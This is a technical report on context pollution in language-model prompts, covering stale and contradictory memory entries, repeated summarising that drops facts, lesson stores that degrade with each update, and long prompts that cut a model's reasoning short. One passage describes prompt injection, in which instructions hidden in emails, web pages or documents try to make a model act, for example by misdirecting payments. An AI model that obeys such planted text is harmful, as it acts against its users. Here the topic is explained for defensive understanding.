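# Context pollution in LLM prompts: how stale, contradictory and duplicated summaries make answers worse

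## How outside information gets into a prompt

Context pollution occurs when text added to a language model's prompt makes the answer worse. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, and the user often writes only a small part of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and coding agents such as Claude Code add project notes, calendars, stored facts about the user and summaries of past sessions. In this report, an entry is one item that the software adds. Entries often help because they give the model information about the user's situation that it would otherwise lack. But they can also be wrong from the start, go out of date, contradict or repeat one another, or accumulate until the useful ones are hard to find.

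### What a model reads

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the text a model can read at once, measured in tokens. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model's answer and its intermediate reasoning count toward the same limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a maximum of one million tokens, enough for several novels.

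To produce the next token, the model uses attention to weight the earlier tokens in the context window, and it draws mostly on those with the highest weights. In a question about the version in production, words such as "version" and "production" tend to raise the weight of any passage that mentions them, and attention has no separate test for whether the passage is true. A date on an entry can change the outcome, but the model treats it only as more text to weigh. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* compares attention to a budget that every added token draws down, since n tokens form n² pairs. A prompt twice as long therefore has four times as many relationships to capture.

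Software adds entries to the prompt because the model keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless". A chat application makes the conversation seem continuous by resending the earlier messages with every new one. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input at each turn. *Position* (2025), a critique of treating language-model agents as ordinary agents, argues that any continuity a user sees depends on how the earlier text is selected, summarised or appended, and that earlier decisions can disappear or flip if that text is incomplete or altered.

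### Five routes into the prompt

The added text can be much longer than the user's question. In a session simulated in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code loads about 7,850 tokens before the user types a 45-token request to fix a login bug. Anthropic's general instructions take up 4,200 of the loaded tokens. Most of the rest describe the project, the user's preferences and earlier work.

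Much of that remainder comes from instruction files, which load into every session whether or not they are relevant to the question. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md, where a team keeps build commands, coding conventions and notes on the project's layout, and can also read AGENTS.md, the equivalent for other coding agents. According to Anthropic's manual, Claude Code collects these files from the working folder and every folder above it and joins them end to end, so none overrides another. If two instructions contradict each other, the model may follow either. Anthropic tells users to review the files periodically, and Claude Code has a command that searches them for contradictions and for references to files that don't exist.

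ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved statements about the user, such as a note that they would travel to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's June 2026 account of a redesign, says that these statements tended to go stale. In its example, a user at home in California asks for take-out that is still open tonight, and ChatGPT recommends all-night places in Singapore. In an FAQ quoted by the technology site Thurrott, OpenAI added that memories could contradict one another, such as "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ...". The redesigned system rewrites memories in the background, so that "You're going to Singapore" becomes "You went" once the trip is over. On questions where the passage of time matters, OpenAI's internal tests put accuracy at 52.2% for the 2025 system and 75.1% for the 2026 one, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major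 upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. Memory also lets ChatGPT recommend a flash trigger that fits the user's own underwater camera instead of giving a generic shopping list.

A third route is retrieval. Software searches a database or a set of files for passages that resemble the question and copies the best matches into the prompt. ChatGPT does this with a user's uploaded files and, through connected apps, with email. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a list of sources under the reply, from which the user can open the file, email or past chat that contributed, though the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. Retrieval can also happen later, while the model is working. Claude Code's model can search the project's files with ordinary commands when it needs them. Anthropic's engineers point out that this avoids the problem of an outdated index.

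Summaries of long conversations also enter the prompt. When a session nears the limit of the context window, Claude Code can replace the conversation with a summary, a step Anthropic calls compaction. The summary keeps the user's requests, the files examined, the errors and their fixes, and the remaining work. It omits full tool outputs, including the exact code the model had read. In Anthropic's simulation, the summary is 12% of the length of the text it replaces. Shortening the history this way need not make answers much worse. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing each of a model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often matched or beat using the full transcript. But a summary can mislead the model if circumstances change after it is written. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) tested agents in software environments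 whose tools changed between versions. When agents carried summaries, a larger share of their failures came from not discovering tools. The paper attributes this to summaries that misled the agents about what was currently available.

The remaining route is a status report from a tool or another agent. Claude Code loads the project's version-control state (the current branch, changed files and recent commits) at the end of its standing instructions. It can also hand a research task to a subagent, a second instance of the model with its own empty context window. In Anthropic's simulated session, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token report. The main model works from that report and can't catch an omission unless it opens the files itself.

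### Pollution, rot and prompt injection

Whether an entry pollutes depends on a comparison. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) states it formally for one kind of added text, the model's own earlier replies: they pollute when, on average over many cases, a correct answer is less likely with them in the prompt than with the user's messages alone. The same inequality works for entries of any kind:

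P(correct | question and entries) < P(correct | question alone)

The right-hand side is the no-injection baseline, which is the accuracy of the same model on the same task without the entries. "Injection" here means only that software inserted the text. Accuracy below that baseline is net harm. This measure doesn't consider whether an entry is true, so a true entry is harmful if it draws the model towards the wrong fact, while a false one that never affects the answer is harmless. Harm also depends on the task. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports large gains from dropping the model's earlier replies when the user's messages already contained the whole problem. In a customer-service test where those replies held the only record of what the tools had returned, dropping them reduced success to zero on every model.

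Context rot is the fall in a model's reliability as its input grows longer. Length can reduce reliability even when the extra text is filler, which is unrelated to the question and can't be mistaken for the answer. Every entry adds length, so experiments have to separate the effect of an entry's content from the effect of its length, usually by replacing the suspect text with filler of the same length. Huang and colleagues did this with 150 real conversations, in which a classifier model flagged 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%) for repeating an error, an assumption or a habit from an earlier reply. They took the 96 cases that fell into the three most common types, replaced all the earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages or code of equal length, and generated the answers again. The classifier flagged none of the new answers.

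The method made a clean result likely, because filler contains no earlier reply to carry over and the researchers retested only cases that the classifier had already flagged, some of which might have vanished on any second attempt. The swap shows that equal length did not reproduce these particular errors, but it leaves open whether length caused others that the classifier was not looking for.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or document, hoping that a model will obey it, for example by sending money to the wrong account. The instruction arrives by the same routes as honest entries. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defences, lists these routes as tool descriptions, tool results, retrieved documents, memory, installed skills and messages from other agents, and notes that content from any of them can become evidence for a later decision. Users let many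 decisions depend on that evidence, such as which bill to pay. Some writers count attacks as pollution, and the NHIMG security glossary entry *Context Window Pollution* includes adversarial text in its definition. A successful attack does lower accuracy, so the inequality alone would not exclude it. But attacks have a different cause and so need a different remedy. A defence against attackers has to establish who may give the model orders, which will not catch a deployment note that a colleague wrote in good faith on Monday and nobody corrected on Wednesday.

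### Where the terms come from

Programmers noticed the problem before they had a name for it. In January 2025 Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, quoted the developer of the coding tool aider, whose experience was that every model became confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. On 18 June Willison reposted a comment from the forum Hacker News by a user called Workaccount2, who coined the term "context rot". Workaccount2 wrote that quality fell as the context grew, especially when it grew with "distractions and dead ends", and that with Gemini 2.5 the decline showed at around 100,000 tokens even in good context. Workaccount2's remedy, having the model summarise the session and starting a new one from the summary, also brings outside information into a prompt.

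Four days later Drew Breunig, in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, sorted the failures into four types:

- *Context poisoning*: an error enters the context and later steps keep referring to it. Breunig took the term from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5, where an agent playing Pokémon pursued impossible goals after false information entered its list of goals.
- *Context distraction*: the history grows so long that the model leans on it and neglects what it learned in training. Beyond 100,000 tokens the same agent tended to repeat old moves instead of making new plans.
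- *Context confusion*: superfluous material shapes the answer. A small Llama model failed on a query when it had descriptions of 46 tools and succeeded with 19, although all 46 fitted in its window.
- *Context clash*: parts of the context conflict. Researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce split single prompts over several messages, and scores fell by 39% on average, because the models' premature answers stayed in the conversation.

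The evidence for the four types is uneven. DeepMind called its observation about repeated moves anecdotal, and the tool example concerns one small, compressed model, while the Microsoft and Salesforce experiment covered a range of models, including OpenAI's o3. But the types separate causes that the term "context rot" had covered together. For example, distraction comes from the prompt's length, whereas clash can occur in a two-line prompt.

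Writers use "context rot" and "context pollution" in different ways. Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025), a technical report that tested 18 models, tied "context rot" to input length, and Anthropic's documentation now defines it in much the same way. Willison, in *How to Fix Your Context*, presented all four of Breunig's types as patterns of context rot, and *Context Engineering* (2026) does the same. The practitioners' glossary Understanding Data defines it as the slow accumulation of stale and irrelevant text. Anthropic's engineers used "context pollution" loosely for anything that degrades a context window of any size, while Huang and colleagues narrowed it to a model's own earlier replies. Two papers with the same phrase in the title may therefore have measured different things.

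### Seven entries about a billing service

Suppose a user asks an assistant which version of the billing service is running in production, the system customers use, and which engineer is on call to respond if something breaks. Engineers try out each version first in staging, a separate copy of that system. Software has put seven entries into the prompt.

| Entry | Origin and date | Content | Fault |
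|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Deploy summary, Monday | Production: 2.3 | Stale |
| E2 | Ticket digest, Tuesday | Production: 2.3 | Copy of E1 under a later date |
| E3 | Handover note, undated | Production: 2.3 | Copy of E1 with no date |
| E4 | Deployment status, Wednesday | Production: 2.4 | None |
| E5 | Staging summary, Wednesday | Staging: 2.5 | Rival to E4 |
| E6 | Roster, Wednesday | On call: Ana | Contradicts E7 |
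| E7 | Chat digest, Wednesday | On call: Ben | Contradicts E6 |

E1 is a stale entry, meaning it was true when written but no longer is. The current value is version 2.4, which replaced the obsolete value, 2.3. E2 and E3 only repeat E1, so they add no evidence, but they make one outdated observation look like three reports against one. E2 is more misleading than E3 because its date is when the digest was written, a day after anyone last checked the system. E3 has no date, so a rule of trusting the latest entry can't be applied to it.

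E5 is accurate, but it is a rival, an entry similar enough to the needed one to be mistaken for it. It has the right service, the right day and the highest version number in the prompt. It is harder to tell whether Ana or Ben is on call. Ben may have taken over the shift in a chat after the roster came out, or the digest may have garbled a message about next week. Both entries are dated Wednesday and nothing else in the prompt shows which is right, so a good reply gives 2.4 for the version and reports the disagreement about who is on call.

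All seven entries together run to a few dozen words, so length can hardly explain a wrong answer. The entries are also unlikely to do net harm on the version question. Without them the model could only guess at the version or admit ignorance, so a prompt that produces 2.4 even half the time beats that baseline. E1 still pollutes the prompt if the model would answer 2.4 more often without it. Accuracy scoring counts "I don't know" and a confident "2.3" as equally wrong, but only the second could send an engineer looking for a fault in code that production stopped running two days ago.

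## How errors enter when a model writes the summaries

E5, the staging summary in the billing example, is accurate, but it is a shortened version of a longer record. Suppose the record was this line in an engineer's log: "Wed 14:10, billing 2.5 on staging, refunds pass with test card processor, live processor not tried." A model summarising the day might write "Billing 2.5 works in staging (Wed)", which is still true but omits that the live processor was not tried. On Friday a second model call combines that line with forty others in a weekly summary and writes "Billing 2.5 works", dropping the date and the mention of staging. Although neither step invented anything, an assistant asked whether 2.5 is ready for customers now has a reason to answer yes.

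### What one summary loses

An assistant that has only the Friday summary can't work out what is missing, because different histories can produce the same summary. A log in which 2.5 had passed every test in production would also be summarised as "Billing 2.5 works". *KVMem* (2026), a paper on agents with very long working histories, expresses this as C(H₁) = C(H₂) although H₁ ≠ H₂, where C is the step that turns a history H into a summary. The summarising model also has to choose what to keep before anyone has asked the question.

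Models can easily drop qualifiers when they summarize, because a sentence reads well without them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. In a direct comparison with summaries by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing an overly broad claim. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, but the newer ones tended to do worse. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) still found people's summaries more faithful than models' summaries, and models erred most on claims that needed reasoning or synthesis beyond the source.

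Summarizing damages standing instructions in the same way. *KV-LTM* (2026) gives "use type hints everywhere" as an example and reports another researcher's test of 50 conversations, each with 50 turns and four planted facts. The software compressed the history every 40 turns, so each conversation should have been summarized only once. Afterwards the system reproduced 14.0% of the planted facts exactly, compared with 89.5% when it could search the original text.

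In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy fell over several rounds of summarizing. They generated ten long software-development conversations and put 1,146 questions about them to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With the whole conversation in the prompt, it answered 90.1% correctly. They then summarized each conversation to a sixth of its length and added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project, and accuracy fell to 43.2%. Two more rounds brought it to 36.8%, so most of the drop came in the first round. Part of the drop may come from the added text, because a small model could miss a fact that the summary had kept. The team was also promoting an alternative, training the facts into the model itself.

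### Why rewriting compounds the loss

*ConCise* (2026) explains why a summary of a summary can't recover what the first one dropped. Let Z be some facts from early in a project, σ₁ the first summary that covers them, and σ₂, σ₃ and so on the later rewrites. If the later material never repeats those facts, each rewrite can learn about Z only from the summary before it, so

I(Z; σ₁) ≥ I(Z; σ₂) ≥ I(Z; σ₃) ≥ …

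where I(Z; σ) is the mutual information, roughly how much a reader of σ can learn about Z. The inequality allows for a perfect copy, which would lose nothing. But models often fail to copy perfectly even when nobody has asked them to shorten anything. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) gave 19 models long chains of editing jobs on documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions the frontier models it tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted 25% of the content on average. The errors were sparse but severe, and nothing in the documents flagged them.

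Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tracked 20 project decisions through repeated summaries. Each decision departed from common practice (for example, "Retry limit is 7, not 3") and came up once in an 88-turn conversation. The model kept 91% of the decisions after one summary, 62% after a second that covered the first summary and further work, and 46% after a third. Compression also rose from 9-fold to 31-fold, so the drop reflects heavier compression as well as repeated summarizing.

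When a decision disappeared, the model went back to the usual default and expressed no doubt. In a second test, Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 drug measurements into about 3,000 characters and asked for 20 of them. This time the model gave eight correctly and said it lacked the other twelve. Someone who asks for a missing measurement discovers the gap, but few people would think to ask about the retry limit before the code goes wrong. The rates depend heavily on the set-up. The same model kept 40% of the measurements at 36.7-fold compression but none at 20-fold in the paper's later comparison of four models. Zahn and Chana also use the paper to argue for their own database.

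### Lessons that got worse with each update

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that write down lessons from finished tasks and read them before starting the next task. Their cleanest experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. In each puzzle, the model gets pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second (for example, "recolour the largest object") and writes a Python function that applies it.

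The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without stored lessons. They went through the set ten times, showing the model one puzzle at a time with its correct solution and having it update its lessons after each. With those lessons in the prompt, GPT-5.4 solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results show that it is the success rate.) When GPT-5.4 instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it solved 18 of the puzzles.

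Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked puzzles the model had just solved, and a model won't always repeat a success. Ten repeats of the experiment gave a smaller gap, with 55.8% for one-at-a-time updates and 70.0% for a single batch. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% with no lessons, 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten. The researchers chose the 33 for their success rate without lessons, which inflates the first figure. That can't explain the 17-point drop between the first pass and the tenth, by which point the lessons were doing net harm.

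The stored text shows how this happened. After ten passes over the 19 puzzles, the store held a single entry. Its instructions were to find a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever was left. On a new puzzle that only required erasing one colour, GPT-5.4 followed the entry and failed all ten test grids, but it passed all ten without the entry. In another run, the first version of a lesson about frames included a note that the surviving objects are sometimes mirrored. A later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and the final version replaced recolouring with shifting. GPT-5-mini saw the same puzzle, which was about the largest object, 50 times. Its first lesson mentioned "max size", but its last referred to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which doesn't specify what to measure. Some rewrites also spliced together parts of different lessons, creating rules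 that no puzzle used. Lessons drawn from failed attempts introduce further errors.

Newer models showed a similar pattern. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran four of them as coding agents that could inspect, revise and delete their own lessons, and tested each on 50 puzzles:

| Model | No lessons | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
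| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ended 10 points below the no-injection baseline, GLM 5.2 ended level with it, and Claude Sonnet 5 stayed above it. Ten points is only five puzzles, and using the best of several checkpoints as the peak exaggerates the later decline. But the pattern recurred in WebShop, a simulated online store, where the success rate was 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples and 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no lessons. All seven published memory systems tested fell from their peak in at least one setting.

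To find out which part of the update made results worse, the researchers restricted how GPT-5.4 could revise its lessons after each of 400 puzzles. Without lessons, it scored 38.6%.

| What each update could do | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
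| Keep the solved puzzles themselves, with no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging single step. The table supports that only weakly, since banning it gained 6.8 points by itself, no more than the standard deviation between runs of the default method. Hiding the old entries from the model gained another 20 points, apparently because an early mistake no longer shaped later lessons. That gain was absent when the model updated after every eight puzzles. Hiding the entries also kept the model from noticing repeats, and in the same eight-puzzle setting the store grew to nearly five times as many entries and overran the context window.

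The collapse had little to do with prompt length. A control experiment padded the prompt with other puzzles, without their solutions. Increasing the prompt from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's score only from 44.2% to 42.0%, and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither change was statistically significant over ten runs. The control didn't measure the effect of the first 99,000 tokens, since both conditions included them. But the rewritten lessons were much shorter than that, and in the 19-puzzle experiment they had shrunk to one entry by the time scores were lowest.

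Much of the harm depended on how heavily the solver relied on the lessons. An automatic prompt optimiser raised accuracy with the collapsed store from 47.9% to 66.3%. Its final instruction was to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint" and to reason from the examples first.

### Context collapse and small additions

A single rewrite can also ruin a store of notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from AppWorld, a test in which an agent writes code to do errands in simulated apps for email, payments and music. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites all its notes after every task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. Without notes the agent scored 63.7%, so the rewrite turned a 3-point gain into a 6.6-point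 loss. The paper calls this context collapse.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues recorded another case in a text game about household chores, where GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries into one in a single update. The three models that relied on those entries then completed 6, 10 and 13 fewer of the 48 tasks. All three still did better than with no entries, so a collapse can destroy much of a store's value without causing net harm.

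Zhang, Hu and colleagues responded with a method called ACE, which keeps notes as a list of short items and never has a model rewrite the whole text. Each item has an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or misled. After a task, one model call extracts lessons and a second writes only the new items. Ordinary code then adds these to the list, so a bad update can't wipe out the earlier ones. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, the agent scored 76.2% with small additions and 67.3% when the same system rewrote its notes in full.

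A drawback of ACE is that its notes lengthen the prompt. Over the same 160 evaluation tasks, the agent with ACE used 58.6 million input tokens, compared with 27.5 million for the agent without notes. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of ACE's input came from the provider's cache, which cut the input cost by 82.6%, but cached text still takes up room in the context window. Making small additions also leads to repetition, because the same lesson can be added again in different words. ACE therefore compares items by meaning, merges those that are nearly alike, and prunes the list when it reaches a set limit. A large limit may be unnecessary, since accuracy on a test of labelling financial documents was 78.6% with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 78.3% with 100,000.

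Small additions keep old items from being overwritten, but a new item can still be wrong, or become wrong when circumstances change. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran ACE for 400 steps on AppWorld, its score fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5.

### When a summary beats the raw record

Putting the original records in the prompt avoids the losses from summarizing, and it works well while the records fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered almost every question that Zahn and Chana asked with up to 7,000 facts in its prompt, but 8,000 facts exceeded its 200,000-token window. A million-token window would hold about 36,000 facts, but a large project can have more. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that raw history needs no extra model calls but takes up the window in proportion to its size, and describes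 it as practical only for small histories.

A model can also answer better from good summaries than from longer material. In the AppWorld tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% with no added notes, 46.0% with as many worked examples as would fit in the prompt, and 59.4% with ACE's lessons. The worked examples contained more detail, but the model had to work out the general procedure from them each time.

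The results of Zhang, Lin and colleagues are also weaker evidence against summarising than their title suggests, and count much more against repeated rewriting. In their comparisons on AppWorld and the household game, the "trajectory logs" that usually beat the rewritten lessons were themselves summaries. A model condensed each attempt once, and the basic version of the method didn't change the text after that. With all of these logs in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini completed 90% of the household tasks, compared with 79% using ACE and 54% with nothing added. On AppWorld, though, ACE beat every version of the logs for two of the four models, by 3 and 4 points.

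Other designs are meant to make the first summary safer. *Chain of Summaries* (2025) has a model generate difficult questions about a document and revise its summary until the summary can answer them, which partly makes up for not knowing the real question in advance. The resulting summaries were shorter than the original web pages and easier for models to use. The summarising prompt in *MESA* (2026) tells the model to copy numbers, dates, identifiers and error messages exactly. For the billing log, that would preserve "2.5" and "Wed", but perhaps not "live processor not tried".

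*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps the raw records, writes a fresh summary for each task and then discards it, so a model never summarises an old summary. Each task needs an extra model call, but someone who asked on Friday whether billing 2.5 was ready for customers would get an answer based on a summary of Wednesday's log written for that question.

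## Extra length and competing entries

Even a faithful summary shares the prompt with everything else the software loads. On a busy day E4, the correct status report in the billing example, might sit among hundreds of calendar items and notes on other projects, as well as the entries that give an older version or the staging version. These other entries can make answers worse by lengthening the prompt and, in some cases, by competing with E4. Deciding what to delete depends on which effect is larger. If length is the main problem, removing a thousand tokens of calendar items helps as much as removing any other thousand tokens. But deleting three short lines could help more than deleting the whole calendar if theGREATER harm comes from competing entries.

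### How an entry loses attention

A model runs many attention calculations side by side, and researchers call each one a head. A head scores every earlier token by how well it matches what the model needs at that moment, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The conversion, known as softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. To keep the sums simple, treat each entry as a single item. Let the needed entry have the score s, and let N other items all score m lower. The needed entry's share of the attention is

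e^s / (e^s + N e^(s − m)) = 1 / (1 + N e^(−m))

With a margin of m = 5, each of the other items gets e^(−5), or 0.0067, of the weight that the needed entry gets. Ten such items leave the needed entry with 0.94 of the attention, a hundred leave it with 0.60, and a thousand leave it with 0.13. At m = 10, the needed entry keeps 0.96 among a thousand items and 0.69 among ten thousand. It gets at least half the attention as long as the number of other items, N, is no larger than e^m, so each extra point of margin raises that limit by a factor of about 2.7.

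If the filler is replaced by one rival that scores only 0.5 below the needed entry, the rival gets e^(−0.5), or 0.61, of the needed entry's weight. That is as much as 90 fillers get in total at a margin of 5, so in both cases the needed entry keeps 0.62 of the attention. On the version question, E4 has four rivals: the staging summary and the three entries that give the obsolete value. If each scored 0.5 below E4, E4 would keep only 0.29 of the attention in a prompt of a few dozen words. Reducing it that far with filler alone would take about 360 items.

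The formula leaves out a lot. Real scores vary from item to item, and a longer text has more chances to contain something that scores high by chance, so the margin tends to shrink as N grows. A model has many heads in many layers, which respond to different things, and some heads put much of their attention on the first few tokens whatever those tokens are. A model that reasons in writing also recalculates its attention for every new token, so it can copy out two entries and compare them.

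The formula also leaves out where the lost attention goes. Ninety fillers contribute fragments that support no particular answer, whereas the staging summary contributes "2.5", but the formula counts both as the same loss. It also implies that filler takes attention from the needed entry and its rival in equal proportion, so the needed entry outweighs a rival scoring 0.5 lower by about 1.6 to 1, however long the prompt becomes.

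### Longer prompts without rivals

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into the facts and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated text between them. The problems came from tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) and coding (HumanEval), plus a made-up task of adding three variables from a list of 50. In a separate call, they asked two small open models to recite the facts and the question, and counted any departure from the original as a failure.

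With essays by the programmer Paul Graham as the unrelated text, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as it did without the essays. Its accuracy on those problems still dropped by 24.2%. The model could still find and copy the text, but it was worse at using it. In one of the paper's examples, after 25,000 blank spaces, a model correctly worked out that the variable x2 equals 100, then wrote three steps later that it did not have the value of x2.

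The separate calls weaken the inference a little. Perfect recitation shows that the model could find the facts when told to copy them, but not that it attended to them equally well while solving the problem, when it wasn't instructed to look back.

The content of the essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried filling the gap with spaces. At 30,000 spaces, Llama's score on the variable sums still fell by 48% and Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K fell by 30%. When they moved the facts to the end of the prompt, right beside the question, scores still fell by up to 20%. Then they masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question, but kept the position numbers of the two 30,000 apart. All eight scores fell, by between 7.9 and 50 points, and Llama's coding score went from 57.3% to 7.3%.

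The attention formula can't explain the masking result, because masked text receives no attention and N is effectively zero. Something about the distance itself must have made the answers worse, and it is debatable whether the same effect occurs in an ordinary long prompt.

The larger commercial models gave mixed results. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still scored 100% on the variable sums and lost only 1 point on MMLU, but it lost 7 points on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The Claude figures are too doubtful to rely on. The paper reports that Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, far more than any other commercial model lost on any test. But its Claude results for variable sums and coding are identical, including the starting score, which suggests a copying error, and it names two different Claude versions for the same column. All three models are also well over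 a year old.

The paper's remedy is to have the model first copy out everything relevant, then answer from a new, short prompt containing only the copied text and the question. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Part of that gain was unrelated to length, since the same procedure raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without the essays. GPT-4o gained 4 points on one question-answering test at 32,000 tokens and did not improve on another at 128,000.

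Reciting works only if the model finds the right text. On the question-answering tests, the small open models did worse with reciting than without it, because any text they failed to copy was missing from the second prompt. The second prompt also omits any competing entries the model didn't copy, so the success of reciting does not by itself prove that length was the problem.

### Less checking in longer prompts

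Most leading models now reason in writing before they answer, and unrelated text can shorten that reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five such models 400 olympiad-level math problems, first on their own and then after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
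|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The models did not treat the Shakespeare passage as part of the problem. When the researchers read one model's reasoning, they found only brief remarks dismissing the passage as irrelevant. The losses were also concentrated on medium and hard problems, as one would expect if the models were skipping work that easy problems don't need.

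Most of the missing text was the model checking its answer. On a set of easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer 12.4% sooner with the passage in its prompt and wrote 36.1% less after that point. To see whether the prompt itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was nearly finished, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front of the same reasoning. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less than half as often. The added text also made the model more confident in identical work. When it assessed reasoning written without the passage, it gave the top confidence score in 62% of cases with no added text and in 90% with 16,000 tokens.

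The shorter reasoning probably explains only part of the drop in scores. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text until it reasoned at nearly its normal length in long prompts. It still scored 93.8% on a mathematics test after 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare, compared with 96.1% without them. In another experiment, the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning that a model had written after the irrelevant passage. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the passage stayed in the prompt and to 71.8% when they removed it. An instruction to reason as thoroughly as possible raised Gemma's and Qwen's scores by about 3 or 4 points but lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 2.

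Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens when the question followed an unrelated one in the same conversation, but its score fell by less than a point. On the same test, gpt-oss-120b's score fell by more than 20 points after the Shakespeare passage.

Even a few hundred unrelated tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on average, and longer passages shortened it by about half. This may be why Zhang, Lin and colleagues found so little difference between 99,000 and 790,000 tokens in their padding experiment, since any harm from the first few thousand tokens was present in both conditions.

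### One sentence among its near-copies

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, comes to almost the opposite conclusion from Du and colleagues. The experiment kept the length of the prompt and the position of the needed sentence fixed, and changed only the text around it. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu compared four kinds of surroundings:

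- no other text;
- neutral filler, which was random numbers, random words or one sentence repeated over and over;
- competing statements in the same form, with nouns drawn at random from a list of 51;
- filler that the software masked, as in the test by Du and colleagues.

Because the nouns were random, most competing statements gave the code of something else. Only those that gave the river a different code competed in the full sense, and their average number rose from 0.8 in prompts of 512 tokens to 50.5 in prompts of 32,768 tokens.

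The five models were small, with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Liu could read their attention weights directly. Liu measured loss in units called nats, by taking the natural logarithm of how many times less likely the right code became than in the prompt with no other text. A loss of 1 nat means that the right code became about 2.7 times less likely.

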